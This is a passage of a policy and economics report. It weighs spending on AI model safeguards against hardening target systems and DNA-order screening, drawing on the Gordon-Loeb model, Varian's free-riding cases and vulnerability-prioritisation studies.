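At equal cost, hardening reduces harm more than the safeguard does once more than about 30% of attackers can switch. If the safeguard is already in place and nobody can switch, hardening prevents only another $2.75 million in harm, because there is much less harm left to halve. A $4 million hardening project would then cost more than it saves, but it would be worth buying if 30% of attackers could switch.

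The 30% threshold assumes that all three groups are equally able to switch. If only the middle group could switch, 14 of the 100 people would be enough to make hardening the better choice. If only the least committed group could, it would take more than 40.

### How much should one organisation spend?

The Gordon-Loeb model, named after two economists of information security, is a standard way to work out how much a company should spend on protecting its data. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, restate it. A company faces a probability v of a breach that would cost it L. If it spends z on security, the probability falls to S(z, v). The company chooses z to maximise

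[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

A firm should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of functions relating spending to the probability of a breach, the best amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without that spending.

This is a ceiling, and the best amount is often much lower. The simplest case is S = v / (1 + αz), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The best spending is (√(αvL) − 1) / α, which never exceeds 25% of the expected loss. Security isn't worth buying if α is very low, and a small amount of spending is enough if α is very high.

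*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) gives an example in which the most vulnerable asset doesn't get the most money. A company has two databases, each worth $100 million, with an 80% chance of a breach at one and 60% at the other. The example assumes that spending z million dollars on protecting a database divides its breach probability by (1 + z)³ for the first and (1 + z)² for the second.

| Spending on one database | Fall in expected loss, 80% database | Fall in expected loss, 60% database |
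|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $70.0 million | $45.0 million |
| Second | $7.0 million | $8.3 million |
| Third | $1.7 million | $2.9 million |
| Fourth | $0.6 million | $1.4 million |
| Fifth | $0.3 million | $0.7 million |

The company should spend $3 million on the more vulnerable database and $4 million on the less vulnerable one. The total benefit is larger at the more vulnerable database, but after the first million spent on each, every further million reduces harm more at the less vulnerable one.

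The 37% rule assumes that each extra dollar buys less protection than the last, and researchers have found exceptions where the model's mathematical assumptions fail. One likely exception is when attackers compare costs with gains. In the earlier example where 100 people shared a jailbreak, adding $100 to each person's costs would deter nobody, but adding $110 would deter them all. The first $100 would have no effect without the last $10, so a defender might do better to finish one defence than to start several.

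The original model also treats the number of attacks as fixed. Matsuura extended it so that spending can reduce both the number of attacks and their chance of success. If the deterrent effect is strong enough, a company should spend heavily even on its most vulnerable systems.

A more serious problem for AI misuse is that the company counts only its own losses. If a developer would bear 5% of the $19 million of harm in the three-group example, its expected loss would be $950,000 and its spending ceiling about $350,000, compared with about $7 million if it counted everyone's losses. A later version of the model adds other people's losses to L, but a developer has little financial reason to use that version unless a law or its customers make it pay for those losses.

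Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, add that a defence may divert an attack elsewhere. The company that diverts it saves money, but society may save nothing. Similarly, a developer whose safeguards send an attacker to a rival's model protects its own reputation but may not prevent any harm.

### Whose effort counts?

The benefit of a developer's spending also depends on what other developers do. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three cases, using the walls of a city as an illustration:

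- **Total effort:** the wall is as strong as the combined work of all its builders.
- **Weakest link:** attackers climb over the lowest part of the wall.
- **Best shot:** the city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

When several models can do the same task, attackers can pick the one that is cheapest to break, so protection is only as strong as that model's safeguards. If only one developer's model can do the task, that developer's safeguards are the only ones attackers have to break.

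Inventing safeguards is closer to a best-shot problem, because one developer can publish a method that the others copy. Searching for flaws in widely used software is closer to a total-effort problem, because each additional searcher may find a flaw the others missed.

In Varian's model, when security depends on total effort or on the single best effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs makes all the effort and the others free-ride. When security depends on the weakest effort, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, and nobody benefits from exceeding it. Anthropic and OpenAI do exceed it, so they must have other reasons, such as protecting their reputations or preventing misuse for tasks that only their models can do.

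As more companies build capable models, weakest-link defences become less reliable. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of keeping their safeguards strong, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. More developers help with best-shot problems, where one success is enough. If each has an independent 10% chance of inventing a particular new defence, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

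The three cases also call for different laws. If a court makes one party compensate the other for any failure, the party that expects compensation has no reason to make an effort. This does no harm if the other party can do all the work, but a weakest-link defence needs effort from both. Varian shows that a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if its effort fell below a set standard, works better in that case.

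FAR.AI's Minimal Standard could be a starting point for such a rule, because it requires publicly described defences that several developers already use. Kanai and Matsuura point to a risk with minimum standards. They simulated a planned Japanese scheme for rating companies' security and found that generous subsidies for reaching the lowest grade could leave companies with too little incentive to aim higher. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard periodically, which should reduce this risk.

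Once an open-weight model can do the task, attackers can use it however strict the standards for closed models are, so money is then better spent on hardening the systems they target.

### Which flaws should defenders fix first?

Organisations often decide which software flaws to fix first by severity score, a rating from 0 to 10. The score reflects how much a flaw would let an attacker do and how easy it is to exploit, but not whether criminals use it.

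Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, tested how well the severity score predicts attacks. They adapted the case-control method, which researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer by comparing patients with otherwise similar people. Their cases were flaws that Symantec had seen attackers use.

Allodi's *Risk-based vulnerability management* (2015) gives fuller results. He matched each attacked flaw with randomly chosen flaws from the same year that had the same kind of impact, and repeated the sampling 400 times. He then compared how often attackers had used the flaws that would come first under a given rule with how often they had used the rest.

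| Flaws to fix first | Number of flaws | Difference in the chance of attack (percentage points) | Rough share of recorded attacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14,380 | – | 100% |
| Score of 6 or more | 8,341 | 4 | 80% |
| Score of 9 or more | 3,081 | 8 | 80% |
| Score of 9 or more, with a published demonstration exploit | 550 | 42 | 50% |
| Score of 6 or more, with an exploit on criminal markets | 54 | 80 | 30% |

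Severity alone predicted attacks barely better than chance. Fixing all 3,081 flaws with a severity score of 9 or more would still have covered about 80% of attacks. Fixing the 5,260 flaws with scores between 6 and 9 as well would have added little or no coverage. The 54 flaws traded on criminal markets were 0.4% of the total but accounted for about 30% of attacks, on average roughly 100 times as many per flaw as the others.

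The last column converts Allodi's logarithmic scores, which are 6.8 for all flaws and 6.3 for the traded ones. The difference of 0.5 means that the traded flaws account for about a third of the attacks. Fixing them would therefore leave more than half, though Allodi concludes that it would remove almost all of the potential for attack. The traded flaws are the best place to start, but defenders also need to fix others afterwards.

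An earlier paper needs a similar correction. Allodi, Shim and Massacci, in *Quantitative assessment of risk reduction with cybercrime black market monitoring*, estimate that fixing traded flaws would reduce attacks by 91%, compared with 71% for fixing flaws with a score of 9 or more. Their formula is

effectiveness = 1 − (share of low-risk flaws attacked / share of high-risk flaws attacked)

A result of 91% means that a flaw outside the markets was about one eleventh as likely to be attacked as a traded one, not that a fix would prevent 91% of attacks. In the same paper, traded flaws accounted for at most about 40% of attacks in any month.

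These studies used records from home computers between 2009 and 2012, when exploit kits were common, so the numbers may not apply to companies or to 2026. If everyone fixed the traded flaws first, criminals would start using others, though research on work-averse attackers suggests they would switch slowly. AI could speed up that change by making new exploits cheap, including ones that never appear on a market.

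The principle of fixing what attackers use should still hold after the numbers are out of date. Developers could apply it to jailbreaks by first blocking the ones people are sharing or selling.

### Spending against hacking

For hacking tasks that open-weight models can already do, the next dollar would probably reduce harm more if spent on hardening target systems than on strengthening safeguards on the best-defended models. Many of the attackers in autumn 2026 used open-weight models or resold access, so the share who can switch may well exceed the 30% in the example. Hardening also stops attackers who don't use AI.

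Some kinds of hardening are much better value than others. The evidence is strongest for fixing flaws that criminals already use. Using AI to look for unknown flaws is cheap, but it prevents harm only if someone can afford to repair what it finds. Spending on repairs and installation may therefore prevent more harm than spending on further searches, especially at hospitals and small software makers with a backlog.

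Safeguards are a better buy for the newest hacking capabilities, until an open-weight model catches up.

Several of the numbers needed for a proper comparison are missing:

- how many attacks occur, and how many of the people behind them would switch models
- how much an extra dollar of repairs reduces break-ins
- how much refusals cost honest security teams
- how much harm a typical break-in does to people other than the direct victim

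AISI's $168 for a simulated intrusion is a cost to the attacker and can't fill any of these gaps.

### Spending against biological weapons

Recovering from a biological attack is much harder than restoring a computer from a backup. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that AI may help defenders keep up in hacking but not in biology, where it could be much easier to design and release a weapon than to make a vaccine and get it to a whole population. Preventing an attack is therefore worth more in biology than in hacking, and safeguards are one way to prevent one.

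Attackers may also be able to get around a model's biology safeguards by switching to an open-weight model, because these seem to be close behind the leading models in scientific knowledge. But attackers would still need physical materials. *Small models, big threats* suggests that officials identify the materials and data that attacks depend on and protect those. Companies that make DNA to order can do this by screening their customers and orders, which would stop some attackers whichever model they used.

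Screening is also only as effective as the least careful company, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't screen. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from companies with robust screening. That gives companies a commercial reason to screen, but an attacker without federal funding can still buy from one that doesn't. The next dollar might therefore reduce harm most if it went to improving screening at the companies that screen least.

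Experts in the survey described earlier estimated that, if AI made biological attacks easier, safeguards and mandatory screening together would remove most of the added risk of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The annual chance would fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, which means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. That could justify even an expensive programme, but the survey doesn't show which of the two measures to fund first.

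Nobody has good measurements of the other inputs either. Righetti's figure for how many capable people would attempt an attack rests on very few cases. The share of would-be attackers who would switch models is unknown, and so is the share that screening would stop. Expected damage depends mainly on rare catastrophes, for which there is little historical evidence.

### Safeguards first or resilience first?

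The case for putting safeguards first is that a few developers can act quickly and each can block a jailbreak for all its users at once, while hardening requires millions of organisations to act. Running the most effective filters adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, by Anthropic's figures. Timm and colleagues tested developers' safeguards and found that those with weak ones could fix the weaknesses the tests revealed with methods others had already published. The case is stronger for biology, because the damage from one successful attack could be enormous and hard to reverse.

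That is an argument for spending at the developers with the weakest safeguards. It doesn't show that the best-defended developers should spend more, unless their models can do something dangerous that others can't. The argument also depends on safeguards working outside tests. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says the pace of development makes it difficult to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on how well they work.

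One argument for putting resilience first is that safeguards leave some routes to misuse open. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* argues that, as improvements outside the model give more people access to advanced capabilities, resilience can protect communities from risks that other forms of governance miss. A repaired flaw stays repaired when the next open-weight model comes out, and good backups help against any ransomware gang. Hardening also takes years in some places, which is a reason to start before a dangerous capability spreads.

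But resilience also has a free-rider problem. A company that fixes its computers pays the full cost but shares the benefit with its customers and suppliers, so it will tend to spend too little. Public money may do more good where the people at risk can't pay for protection or where the benefits go mostly to others. Resilience also can't be improved for everyone overnight, the way a jailbreak can be blocked, and in biology the available defences may be too slow.

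*International AI Safety Report 2025* recommends layers of defence because every current technique has flaws. In the three-group example, the safeguard and hardening together would reduce harm from $19 million to $2.75 million if nobody could switch. This would save $16.25 million, less than the $23 million sum of their separate savings. Layers protect better than either defence alone, but a funder who adds up the separate estimates will pay too much for the second defence.

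The share of attackers who can switch is probably the most useful input to measure, because in the example it can reduce the safeguard's value from $13.5 million to nothing. Developers could start by comparing records of banned accounts, with privacy protections, to see how often the same people turn up on another company's model. This would miss anyone who had moved to a downloaded model, so the result would be a minimum estimate of switching.
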